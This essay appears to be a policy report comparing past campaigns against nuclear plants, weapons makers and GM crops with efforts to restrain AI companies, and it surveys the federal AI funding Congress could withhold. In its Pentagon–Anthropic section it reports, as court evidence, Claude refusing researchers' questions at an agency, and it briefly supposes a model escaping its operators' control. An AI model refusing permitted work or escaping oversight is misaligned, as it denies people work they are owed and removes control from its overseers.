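A utility usually had a local monopoly, so a state commission set its prices. New Hampshire law, for example, lets the commission fix a utility's rates after a hearing if it finds them unjust or unreasonable (New Hampshire General Court's *Title XXXIV*). In simplified form, the commission allows the utility to collect

revenue = operating costs + (allowed rate of return × rate base),

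where the rate base is the value of the property on which customers must pay a return. Utilities and their critics fought over whether the rate base should include plants that were still under construction.

If the rate base includes unfinished plants, customers start paying the financing costs years before they get any electricity from the plant. In the example above, they would pay about $122 million in the sixth year, and the debt would stop growing. If the rate base excludes unfinished plants, the utility has to borrow more to pay the interest. It can normally recover that interest from customers later, but only once the plant is running. So a ban on charging for unfinished plants makes the shareholders' money depend on getting the plant finished and licensed, which the interveners were trying to prevent. It doesn't automatically make shareholders pay for the plant.

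### Seabrook

Members of the Clamshell Alliance, a nonviolent anti-nuclear group, made Seabrook famous in the spring of 1977 when they occupied the reactor site and police arrested 1,414 people. The utilities kept building, and the lead owner, Public Service Company of New Hampshire, had more trouble with voters angry about their electricity bills.

The state commission had allowed the company to charge customers for financing the unfinished plant. Kreis, the state's Consumer Advocate, recalls in a newspaper column that Hugh Gallen, a car dealer, campaigned against these charges in 1978 and unexpectedly beat the sitting governor. In May 1979 Gallen signed a law that kept construction costs out of customers' bills until a plant was "actually providing service to consumers." A voter could resent paying for an unfinished plant without having a view on nuclear power, much as a Utah rancher could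 support the MX missile and still oppose the shelters.

Two anti-nuclear groups, the Seacoast Anti-Pollution League and the Campaign for Ratepayers' Rights, then helped defend the law in a 1984 case over its scope. Souter, later a justice of the U.S. Supreme Court, wrote the state court's opinion.

Rayno, a New Hampshire columnist, explains that the ban forced the company to borrow from bond investors instead of collecting the money from its customers. It stopped paying dividends in April 1984 and halted construction for about three months, until the state's Supreme Court let it borrow $425 million. In 1986 the court voted three to two to allow another bond sale (Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant in N.H. Gets OK*). The utilities finished the reactor that year, seven years after they had expected it to start producing power.

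The reactor then sat idle because Massachusetts wouldn't help plan an evacuation. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, federal regulators began requiring emergency plans for the area within about ten miles of a reactor. Six Massachusetts towns were that close to Seabrook, and Governor Michael Dukakis refused to submit plans for them because he thought no plan could work. Federal emergency officials also rejected New Hampshire's plans, saying they would not protect summer crowds on the beaches. The Los Angeles Times' *Utility Claims Bankruptcy as Seabrook Delays Mount*, which reports both decisions, puts the company's investment in Seabrook at $2.1 billion, out of total assets of $2.7 billion. At 10% a year, interest on $2.1 billion would be about $575,000 a day.

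In the summer of 1987 investors refused to lend the company any more, and in October it missed a payment on its bonds. It asked for a 15% emergency rate increase and challenged the ban in court. On January 26, 1988, the state's Supreme Court ruled against it in *Petition of Public Service Company of New Hampshire* (Batchelder, 1988), writing, "Essentially, the company seeks a bailout." Two days later the company filed for bankruptcy, the first large investor-owned utility to do so since the Great Depression.

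Kreis thinks the ban led "inexorably" to this bankruptcy. According to the New Hampshire Supreme Court's *Appeal of Richards* (1991), the company itself blamed the size of its investment, the delay in getting a license, and the ban. The bankruptcy probably required all three. The company could have survived a smaller investment, a prompt license would have let it start charging for the plant, and without the ban its customers would have paid the interest while it waited for the license.

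But the bankruptcy did not stop the reactor. In late 1988 the company proposed a reorganization that would have escaped state regulation and charged customers for Seabrook whether or not it ever ran (Los Angeles Times' *New Hampshire Utility Attempts to Reorganize*). The state instead negotiated a takeover by a larger utility for $2.3 billion and agreed to average rate increases of 5.5% a year for seven years, or about 45% total. Seabrook started up in June 1990, according to RE Magazine's *A Nightmare Named Seabrook*, and it was still running in 2026. Kreis wrote in 2019 that it produced some of the cheapest power in New England, though by then nobody was trying to recover the full cost of building it.

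The ban also hurt some people it was supposed to protect. Two electric cooperatives, which are owned by their customers, had small shares in Seabrook and went bankrupt too.

Georgia later adopted the opposite rule. In 2009 it let utilities charge customers for two new reactors at the Vogtle plant while they were under construction. By 2019, Kreis writes, the project was five years late, its cost had doubled to $28 billion, and its main contractor had gone bankrupt. The owners finished the reactors in 2023 and 2024. The billing rule let them survive delays that would have ruined New Hampshire's utility, though they also had federal loan guarantees and no hostile governor in a neighboring state.

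New Hampshire politicians still argue about Seabrook. After the nuclear plant's cost overruns, the state barred utilities from owning power plants in the late 1990s. In June 2026 legislators approved a partial rollback, and one Republican complained that it moved back toward "the way it was when Seabrook was in effect" (New Hampshire Bulletin's *Nuclear power dominated energy debate in Concord* (2026)).

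### Shoreham

The opposite happened at the Shoreham plant on Long Island, where the owner recovered and the reactor never opened. The Long Island Lighting Company announced the plant in 1965 and expected to spend $65–75 million. By 1973, when it got its construction permit, it had chosen a larger reactor and raised the estimate to $560 million. The final cost was $5.6 billion, according to the New York State Comptroller's *Disposition of the Shoreham Nuclear Power Plant* (1996). About $2 billion of that, or 36%, went to financing, close to the 38% in the worked example.

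In 1983 Suffolk County withdrew from planning an evacuation. County and state officials argued that people could not safely evacuate Long Island during an accident, and the NRC, the federal agency that licensed reactors, would not issue an operating license without a plan (Los Angeles Times' *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening*). The company nevertheless tested the reactor at up to 5% of its capacity in 1985, which contaminated it with radioactivity. Its managers believed that a full license was likely and that waiting would add to the cost.

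That December the state commission ruled that management errors had caused $1.4 billion of Shoreham's cost, and it barred the company from charging customers for that amount. The commission didn't need a ban on construction charges to do this, because it could exclude money that a utility had wasted. Public anger was also growing because Shoreham's backup generators had failed in a test in 1983, a hurricane had left customers without power in September 1985, and a reactor had exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986.

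Opponents delayed the Shoreham plant for years, but the county's refusal to plan an evacuation did not stop the NRC from licensing it. In October 1987 the NRC dropped its requirement that state and local governments take part in evacuation planning, and in April 1989 it gave Shoreham a full operating license.

New York stopped the plant by making a deal with its owner. In 1986 the legislature had created the Long Island Power Authority, which could buy the company or take its property through condemnation. The authority made three bids for the company's shares in the spring of 1988, and the board rejected them all. But the threat of a takeover helped the negotiations, which produced a tentative agreement in May. The company would give up Shoreham in return for rate increases and a recovery plan meant to restore its credit rating, so that it could refinance $2 billion of debt more cheaply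 (Los Angeles Times (1988)). It could also expect a large tax write-off.

Richard Kessel, who later chaired the authority, told the Long Island Press that without this deal Shoreham "would have operated commercially." He helped to close the plant and has a reason to stress the state's role, but the April 1989 license supports his claim.

Customers paid most of the cost. Shareholders absorbed $1.4 billion and received no dividends for five years, but the company could collect the other $4.2 billion from its customers over 40 years. In 1994 the average household paid $424 toward Shoreham, almost a third of its electricity bill. The company's customers paid about twice the national average for power.

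### How much of this did protesters do?

American utilities canceled more than 100 reactors, including every one they ordered between 1974 and 1978. Protesters had not fought most of these as hard as they fought Seabrook, so something else must explain many of the cancellations.

Slower growth in demand is the most obvious explanation. Before the oil crisis of 1973, electricity use had grown by about 7% a year, and utilities ordered reactors expecting that growth to continue. It then fell to less than half that rate. Even on Long Island, where the Shoreham reactor never opened, the state's energy office thought in the 1990s that the area would need no new capacity until 2005.

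Interest rates also rose. Banks' prime lending rate passed 20% in 1980 and again in 1981, although utilities paid less than that on long-term bonds. High rates made every delay more expensive, whoever caused it. The three idle years in the example would add $404 million to the debt at 10% interest and $702 million at 15%.

After Three Mile Island, the NRC ordered safety changes at existing plants and those under construction, so builders had to redo finished work. Long Island Lighting blamed federal rules for most of Shoreham's extra cost, while the state commission blamed the company's managers for a quarter of the total. Both had a motive to blame others: the company wanted to charge its customers, and the commission had approved its rates for years.

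The sociologist John Campbell, in *Collapse of an Industry* (1988), attributes the decline of American nuclear power to how government and business organized it. Dozens of utilities bought different designs from competing manufacturers, and nobody had the authority to standardize them or plan the industry's finances. In his account, opponents exploited weaknesses that the industry already had.

Herbert Kitschelt's *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986) compares anti-nuclear movements in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. It argues that their effect depended on how easily outsiders could get into the political system and how effectively the government could carry out its plans. American opponents could use hearings, courts and state governments, and Washington couldn't easily override them all, which led to delay and stalemate. French protesters had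 few of these openings. They held large and sometimes violent demonstrations, but the state-owned utility kept building reactors. Four countries are too few to isolate one cause, and France also had a stronger reason to build them because it had little oil or coal.

In Kitschelt's comparison, the government paid for the French reactors and private investors paid for most of the American ones, yet protest delayed the American ones more. State ownership did not give French protesters a yearly vote they could win, while American utilities needed many separate permissions and could run out of money waiting for them.

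Weak demand and expensive credit probably would have ended most orders for new American reactors without any protest. Protest mattered more at plants that were nearly complete, where a few years' delay could add hundreds of millions of dollars to the cost. Even there, opponents owed much of their influence to the Three Mile Island accident and to elected officials who had authority over evacuation plans or electricity rates.

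### The boycott of General Electric

INFACT, an American group known for its boycott of Nestlé, began a campaign against nuclear weapons makers in 1984. It considered about a dozen companies and chose General Electric (GE). On June 12, 1986, the fourth anniversary of the large disarmament march in New York, it called on people to stop buying GE products.

Most weapons makers sold no consumer products that protesters could boycott, but GE sold light bulbs and refrigerators. It was the largest consumer-products company doing military work for the Pentagon (Multinational Monitor's *General Electric* (1988)). It also made the neutron "trigger" for every American nuclear bomb, according to Kelle Louaillier, a later director of INFACT, in ICAN's *Compelling a Corporation to End Its Involvement in Nuclear Weapons Production*. GE said it was only filling government orders, and INFACT replied that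 GE lobbied for those orders.

The campaigners were most effective with hospitals. A hospital that bought a scanner elsewhere could cost GE millions, compared with a few dollars for a family that switched light bulbs. GE's medical staff also disliked having to defend bombs while selling lifesaving equipment. In Multinational Monitor's *GE Can Be Beat* (2001), Kathryn Mulvey, then INFACT's director, said the group had documented at least $75 million in lost medical sales, and she put the total loss in the hundreds of millions. Louaillier later gave the medical figure as "over $50 million." Both women ran the organization claiming the success, and GE denied that the boycott had any effect.

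Even the larger documented figure, $75 million over the whole boycott, equaled only about 0.12% of one year's revenue for GE, which was taking in about $60 billion a year by 1992. GE still took the campaign seriously. It prepared its sales staff to answer boycotters, and Mulvey said that its chief executive, Jack Welch, flew to Philadelphia by helicopter to meet religious orders that supported the boycott.

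In November 1992 GE announced that it would sell its aerospace business, which included much of its weapons work, to Martin Marietta for $3.05 billion. INFACT declared victory and ended the boycott when GE completed the sale in April 1993.

GE gave other reasons for selling its aerospace unit. *Aerospace Unit Sale Illustrates GE's Modus Operandi* (Kramer, 1992) quotes Welch's rule that each GE business must be first or second in its market or have a way of getting there. A spokesman acknowledged that the defense industry's prospects also played a part, since the Cold War was over and military budgets were falling. Mulvey answered that GE could have taken a larger share of the shrinking market, and that the boycott had made this less attractive. That is possible, but in 1987 GE had also sold its consumer electronics business, which had more than $3 billion in annual sales and to which INFACT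 had not objected.

*The Military Industrial Complex and Corporate Accountability* (Hartung, 2024), written with INFACT's successor organization, says more modestly that the boycott "helped secure" the end of GE's nuclear weapons work. The evidence supports little more than that. The boycott may have made Welch more willing to sell, but falling defense budgets, set by Congress and the president, gave him a much bigger reason.

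The sale did not shut anything down. Martin Marietta took over the business, and it did not sell light bulbs that people could boycott. GE received $1 billion of the price in Martin Marietta preferred stock, along with two seats on the company's board. After a merger created Lockheed Martin, GE held preferred stock in the combined company until Lockheed Martin retired it in the late 1990s (Los Angeles Times' *GE to Swap Preferred Stock for Lockheed Martin Units*).

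### Genetically modified crops in Europe

European campaigners had more success against genetically modified (GM) crops, which companies such as Monsanto had developed with private money. The first large shipments reached Europe in 1996, the year the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people. The disease made Europeans distrust official assurances about food, although it had nothing to do with genetic engineering. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM crops rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain.

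Campaigners pressured supermarkets, and the British chain Iceland removed genetically modified ingredients from its own-brand products in 1998. Its larger competitors soon followed. They gave up little, because they could buy ordinary soy and corn and most shoppers saw no benefit in the modified kind. Some activists also destroyed test fields, which made trials more expensive.

The companies also needed approval for each crop. In June 1999 five governments said they would block new approvals, and the European Union granted none until 2004. Official inaction helped the protesters, as it had helped the MX missile's opponents, because a new crop stayed off the market unless it was approved. Europe still grows very little GM food, but it imports a lot of GM animal feed, and American farmers kept planting GM crops.

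### Do these cases tell us anything about AI?

Writers on AI protest disagree about how much they can learn from these cases. Optimists point out that small groups beat a rich industry in Europe. In 2023 one optimist estimated that protest had raised the chance of the European moratorium by 30 to 50 percentage points. The estimate was a personal judgment based on reading the history. A critic objected to an early version of the method, which treated the moratorium as certain once protests had begun.

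The optimists also argued in 2023 that the biotechnology lobby of the 1990s had been stronger than the AI lobby. American biotechnology companies spent more than $140 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2003, and the optimists doubted that AI companies were spending at that rate. Skeptics replied that no earlier protest movement had faced companies able to spend tens of billions of dollars on politics. They compared AI to the railroads, which governments considered too important to stop. The optimists answered that a company's actual spending matters more than how much it could spend. They cited the German protesters who helped end nuclear power in their country, even though longer reactor lifetimes would have been worth about €73 billion to the utilities.

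The optimists' comparison of the two industries is out of date. It used a value of around $30 billion for OpenAI, and by November 2026 investors were valuing the company at about 40 times as much. But the skeptics' argument also has a weakness, because money doesn't help a company much when an official refuses to sign off. Long Island Lighting invested billions of dollars in Shoreham and still couldn't make Suffolk County plan an evacuation.

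Hindsight can also make protest look weaker than it was, because once a protest succeeds, people tend to assume that the technology was going to fail anyway. Writers who collect examples of successful protest overstate its effect if they leave out the many campaigns that failed.

Wealth probably matters most because it lets a company wait out delays. New Hampshire's utility had more than three-quarters of its assets in one idle reactor. The largest AI companies have big reserves and are building at many sites, so protesters who stopped one data center would delay only a small part of the construction.

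AI companies also set their own prices. No commission decides whether OpenAI may charge its subscribers for an unfinished data center, so a law like New Hampshire's wouldn't apply. Regulators do still set the prices charged by the utilities that supply the electricity, and customers can argue in rate cases that data centers should pay for the new power plants and lines they need. If the customers win, AI becomes more expensive to run but remains legal.

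A reactor is also tied to its site. Once the utilities had started building at Seabrook, they couldn't move the plant away from Massachusetts. An AI company that can't get a permit in one county can often build in another, or rent computing capacity, and still serve the same customers.

Seabrook's owners started building in 1976 and sold no power from it until 1990, so opponents had 14 years to find an official who would refuse approval. A company can often build a data center in a year or two. Delay could still be costly for AI companies, because chips lose value much faster than reactors do. If $10 billion of chips last five years, a year in storage wastes about $2 billion, plus interest. But the owner can avoid this loss by shipping the chips to a building that is ready, while a utility could not move its reactor.

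## Public money in AI and what Congress could withhold

Congress has some AI funding it could cut, though people who compare AI with nuclear weapons sometimes say it has none. Federal agencies buy AI and pay for research on it. They also subsidize chip factories, lend money to power companies and offer land for data centers. Congress and most state legislatures have given the builders tax breaks. But Congress votes each year on only part of this support, and the companies depend very little on that part.

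### Which support needs a yearly vote

Many of the sums below cover more than AI, because governments rarely keep a separate account for it.

| Support | Size | Legal basis | Yearly vote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense contracts | Up to $200 million each for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, agreed in 2025 | Annual defense appropriation | Yes |
| Civilian contracts | Small; some agencies have paid $1 per user | Agencies' annual appropriations | Yes |
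| Research and national laboratories | About $8.8 billion for the National Science Foundation and $8.4 billion for the Energy Department's science office in fiscal 2026, most of it not for AI | Annual appropriations | Yes |
| Grants for chip factories | $39 billion | CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 | No |
| Tax credit for chip factories | 35% of the investment | Federal tax code | No |
| Energy loans | $1 billion for one reactor restart | Energy Policy Act of 2005, as amended | Not for each loan |
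| Federal land | Four Energy Department sites, chosen in 2025 | The department's standing power to lease land | No |
| Accelerated write-offs | About $363 billion over ten years, for all industries | 2025 tax law | No |
| State sales-tax exemptions | About $1.6 billion in Virginia in fiscal 2025 | State tax codes | Usually no |

Funding for AI contracts and research is most like funding for the MX missile, because agencies need new money from Congress every year. But the National Science Foundation mostly pays university researchers. Cutting the foundation's AI grants would hurt academics who study the technology's risks as well as those who build it, and OpenAI could still train models.

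When Congress created the chip grants in 2022, it fixed their funding for five years in advance, so later opponents had no yearly vote to fight. In August 2025 the Trump administration converted Intel's unpaid grants into shares, giving the government about a tenth of the company, without another vote in Congress. The tax credit for chip factories is less secure. As Congress wrote it in 2025, it covers only projects that begin construction by the end of 2026, so the industry needs a new law to extend it.

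Energy loans need little appropriated money because a 1990 law requires Congress to supply only what the government expects to lose on them. If officials expect to lose 5% of a $1 billion loan, Congress has to appropriate $50 million. In 2025 Congress gave the Energy Department's loan program $1 billion that it can use until September 2028. That November the department lent $1 billion to restart the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, whose power Microsoft has agreed to buy.

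The department also offered companies land for data centers at four sites, including Oak Ridge and Savannah River, where its contractors had made materials for nuclear warheads. The department can sign a lease without a vote in Congress. Congress could still add a funding rider forbidding it to spend money on preparing or managing such leases, but opponents would have to get the rider passed into law.

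Tax breaks are the hardest form of support to reach through appropriations, because appropriations control only money that leaves the Treasury, and tax that a company is excused from paying never enters it. Most tax breaks continue until legislators repeal them, so the industry benefits when Congress is deadlocked.

### What the tax breaks are worth

The federal write-off is worth less than its headline cost suggests. Suppose a profitable company buys $10 billion of servers and pays the federal corporate tax rate of 21%. On the ordinary schedule, it deducts the price over six tax years, starting with 20% in the first year, which saves it $420 million that year. Under the 2025 law, it can deduct the full price in the first year and save $2.1 billion. The ordinary schedule would eventually save it the same amount, so the law only lets it get the money sooner. At an interest rate of 5%, that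 is worth about $170 million, or 1.7% of the price.

A state sales tax exemption can be worth more. Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers, has a 6% sales tax. Without an exemption, the company would owe $600 million on the same servers, and it would owe the tax again whenever it replaced them.

Losing both breaks would add a little under 8% to the cost of the equipment. Companies that raised their capital spending by 84% in a year would probably not stop building because of that increase. If only one state ended its exemption, they could also build the next data center in another state, since about three dozen states offer exemptions.

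Repeal is still easier than a ban in one respect, because Congress can change taxes through reconciliation, a procedure for budget bills that requires only a simple majority in the Senate. The president could veto the result.

### How much Anthropic earns from the government

Contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to a Reuters report on the company's prospectus, which Mint published as *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*.

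Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). One percent of that revenue is $163 million, which would pay for a little over three days of that spending. The true share for 2026 could be somewhat different, because the last full year before the filing was 2025, when the company was much smaller and had not yet fallen out with the Pentagon.

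New sales would also replace the money quickly. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's third-quarter growth at 45%, which he considers poor for the company. At that pace, revenue rises by 1% in about two and a half days.

Civilian agencies have paid AI companies very little. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the rest of the government, offered them Claude for $1 per user in a deal that was due to end on October 31, 2026, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*. OpenAI had charged $1 per agency. Its new agreement sets discounted prices based on use and runs to the end of 2028, so its federal revenue may grow. The GSA says such AI deals have saved $1.4 billion and cover about 3.5 million federal employees. The companies presumably accepted low prices to get those employees used to their products.

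If Congress barred agencies from buying Claude, federal workers would lose the model and Anthropic would lose its classified work and some prestige. The company would still have its commercial customers and could keep training new models.

The large technology companies sell the government much more than AI models. In 2022 the Pentagon signed cloud computing contracts with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle worth up to $9 billion in total. Congress could attach conditions to such purchases, and a company might accept them to keep the business. But $9 billion over several years is a small part of what those four companies earn.

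### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon tried to use its position as a customer to change Anthropic's policy. Government agencies and the military had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to supply agencies doing classified work, according to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*, a Polish report relaying the BBC. But Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

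In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until February 27 to accept it. Anthropic refused on February 26. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these dates from a later court opinion.

On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had kept for foreign adversaries. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* explains that this put at risk a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The designation also required military contractors, suppliers and partners to cut commercial ties with Anthropic.

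The demand on contractors mattered far more than the contract did. Anthropic warned that the designation could cost it billions of dollars in lost business and damage to its reputation, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety*. Anthropic was suing over the lost business and had reason to make the figure large, but a defense contractor that had to choose between the Pentagon and Claude would almost certainly have chosen the Pentagon.

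Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged him in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the designation under a military procurement law was "illegal and baseless." She found that officials were punishing Anthropic for publicly criticizing the government, and that they had given it no chance to respond first. Outlook Business notes that her ruling did not require the Pentagon to keep buying from Anthropic.

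The other law was the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld Hegseth's decision under that act by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains how the two rulings can both stand. The California court had held that the military procurement law requires a bad motive. The appeals court did not dispute this but decided that the 2018 act has no such requirement, so the Pentagon only had to show a reasonable concern about the product. Its evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms. The dissenting judge thought both laws required malicious intent.

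The appeals court's decision covers only work for the Defense Department, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Contractors can't use Claude for that work, but the ruling doesn't forbid them to use it for other customers. Hegseth therefore kept the part of his order that resembles an ordinary buyer's choice but lost much of the part that went further.

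Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that the government opposed the request on November 18. The court had not decided by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast.

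Although the president and the defense secretary backed the order, the Pentagon took about eight months to stop using Claude, missing its first deadline at the end of August. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described the rush to transfer classified work in September. In October a spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). TVN24 reports that Claude was part of Maven, the Pentagon's main system for sorting intelligence, and that people familiar with the matter said staff were still using Claude a week before the announcement.

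This is an awkward precedent for anyone who hopes to restrain AI through government purchasing. The Pentagon used its money to punish a company for setting limits on military AI. It then signed agreements with Google, xAI and OpenAI, so taxpayers were still buying AI. Trump and Hegseth did this under existing laws, without a new vote in Congress.

A later administration could use the same power for the opposite purpose. On the appeals court's reading, a defense secretary may exclude a model that might fail at a critical moment, whatever its maker intended, and that could include a model that escapes its operators' control. Congress could also attach a rider to the defense appropriation, for example to bar the Pentagon from spending money on the two uses that Anthropic had refused to allow. Such a rider would restrict what the military does with AI, as the riders of the 1980s restricted tests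 of space weapons, but it would not stop a company from building a more capable model.

In June 2026, Commerce Department export restrictions had a much greater effect than the loss of a government customer had. The department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide, and the company disabled them for all its customers to be sure of complying, according to Mint. The department later lifted the restrictions.

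### Using broadband money against state AI laws

Congress can also use federal money to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have blocked states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Overriding state law with federal law in this way is called preemption.

The bill's supporters planned to pass it through reconciliation, which required no Democratic votes to end debate in the Senate. But under reconciliation, senators can object to any provision that isn't mainly about the budget, and a plain ban on state AI laws would probably have failed this test. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on money for broadband. In its later form, a state had to pause its AI laws to get a share of $500 million in new funding, an average of $10 million per state. Critics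 argued that the wording might also endanger the rest of a $42 billion broadband program.

The Supreme Court has long allowed Congress to make bargains of this kind. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) it upheld a law that withheld 5% of a state's highway money unless the state set its drinking age at 21. In 2012 it ruled that Congress could not threaten to take away all of a state's Medicaid money, because no state could really refuse. A share of $500 million looks more like the highway case.

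The Senate struck the provision by 99 votes to 1 on July 1, 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Seventeen Republican governors had written to oppose it, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had abandoned a compromise with Cruz because she thought it would weaken her state's protections for children and musicians. As in the land fight over the MX missile, the usual opponents could not have won without conservatives who were defending their own states.

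Supporters tried again that November. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were circulating new preemption language. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, hoped to put it into the annual defense authorization, which Congress almost always passes. To oppose preemption, a member would then have had to vote against a bill that also set soldiers' pay. Opponents in both parties objected, and Congress passed the defense bill in December without the preemption language.

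Trump then tried to use the broadband money without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed an executive order that made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of the roughly $20 billion in program funds that states didn't need for building connections. It also created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. Alan Butler, who runs the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that a president has no power to cancel state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). He has a strong case on the funding too, because only Congress can put conditions on federal grants, unless it has given an agency that power.

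Even a doubtful threat may have some effect. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its broad AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on the lawsuits it faced from the Justice Department and xAI. Federal pressure doesn't fully explain the change, because Colorado's legislators had already postponed the original law in 2025.

In June 2026 two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft bill that would override some state AI laws for three years and write some existing federal programs into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). One AI safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill in July as the FRONTIER Act. It would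 apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and would stop states from adding new duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who has written his own AI safety bill, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

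By early December 2026 Congress had still not passed a law broadly overriding state AI laws, and the November elections had made one less likely. From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that stricter state laws would survive it, and she may go ahead without Obernolte. Lawmakers were also trying to add AI provisions to the fiscal 2027 defense bill, but those backed by House leaders of both parties would restrict exports of advanced chips.

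The new Democratic majorities could use funding votes against the administration. The Justice Department's lawyers need an appropriation every year, and Democrats could write a rider that forbids the department to spend any of it on suing states over AI. As with the MX missile in 1982, both sides would have to weigh one provision against the rest of the money in the bill. Democrats will also be four votes short of the 60 normally needed to end debate in the Senate.

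### Regulators need money too

The agencies that might restrain AI companies depend on yearly appropriations much more than the companies do. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small office in the Commerce Department, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, mostly through voluntary agreements with their developers. For fiscal 2026 the appropriations committees set aside up to $10 million for it. OpenAI reportedly lost that much about every two hours in the third quarter of 2026. The committees gave the $10 million figure in their explanatory statement, which has less force than a law, so the department could probably have spent less.

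The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on AI chips and other sensitive goods, is larger. Congress gave it $235 million for fiscal 2026, up from $191 million the year before. That money has to cover its work worldwide, most of which has nothing to do with AI.

If Congress stopped funding the testing center or the export bureau, the result would depend on what the law requires companies to do. An AI developer needs no federal approval to release a model in the United States, so if the testing center closed for lack of money, models would still come out, but untested. A company that wants to sell certain chips to China does need an export license, and officials can't issue one without funding. During the government shutdown in the autumn of 2025, the export bureau stopped handling most license applications. Cutting off the bureau's money would therefore hold up lawful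 exporters and reduce the risk to smugglers.

Anyone who wants a regulator to survive a hostile Congress should consider what companies may do without its approval, as well as its budget. If a law required a license to train or release a powerful model, the companies would want the regulator to have enough staff, as nuclear utilities did with the NRC. Congress could also give an AI regulator a standing source of money, as it did for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, perhaps from company fees. But Congress would then lose its easiest way to correct a regulator that became too strict or too friendly with the industry.

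A larger budget doesn't guarantee that an agency will do more to restrain AI. By May 2026, in the same fiscal year that Congress raised the export bureau's budget by 23%, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although Lau and colleagues report that none had shipped by then. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating AI companies in 2026, but in July it also asked for comments on a policy statement that could override state AI laws. A vote to increase its budget would have funded both the investigations and the work on that statement.

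### Would public ownership bring back the vote?

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, has proposed an AI wealth fund that would give the public a stake in the industry's gains. Owning shares would not by itself restore the yearly funding vote, because a company doesn't need its shareholders' permission each year to keep operating. If Congress and the fund's managers did nothing, the company would go on training models.

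Alaska has run a public wealth fund on its oil income since the 1970s. Its legislature votes every year, often after fierce argument, on how much of the earnings to pay out to residents. That vote divides up the money but doesn't decide whether companies may pump oil.

A public fund could have more control if its shares carried enough votes to choose a company's directors. But when the federal government took its stake in Intel, it accepted no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most questions. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as letting the founders run the company more or less indefinitely through a special class of share. Congress would probably have to change such arrangements by law, and the owners would fight it in court.

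Ownership could also make restraint less popular, much as jobs at Oak Ridge gave people there a reason to defend warhead production. If every American household received a yearly payment from AI profits, members of Congress who wanted to slow the industry would have to explain to all their constituents why the payment was shrinking.

A government-run AI project would be more like a weapons program. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. If the government owned the computers and employed the researchers, it would need appropriations to pay for both, and opponents could try to delete the money. Expensive public projects can be vulnerable to such efforts. The House ended the Superconducting Super Collider mainly to save money.

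But Congress could give up the vote when it sets up the project. The commission asked Congress to give the executive branch broad authority to sign contracts lasting several years. The government might also hide the budget, as it did for the original Manhattan Project. And if Congress did stop the project, the researchers could join OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which would still be free to build the same thing with private money.

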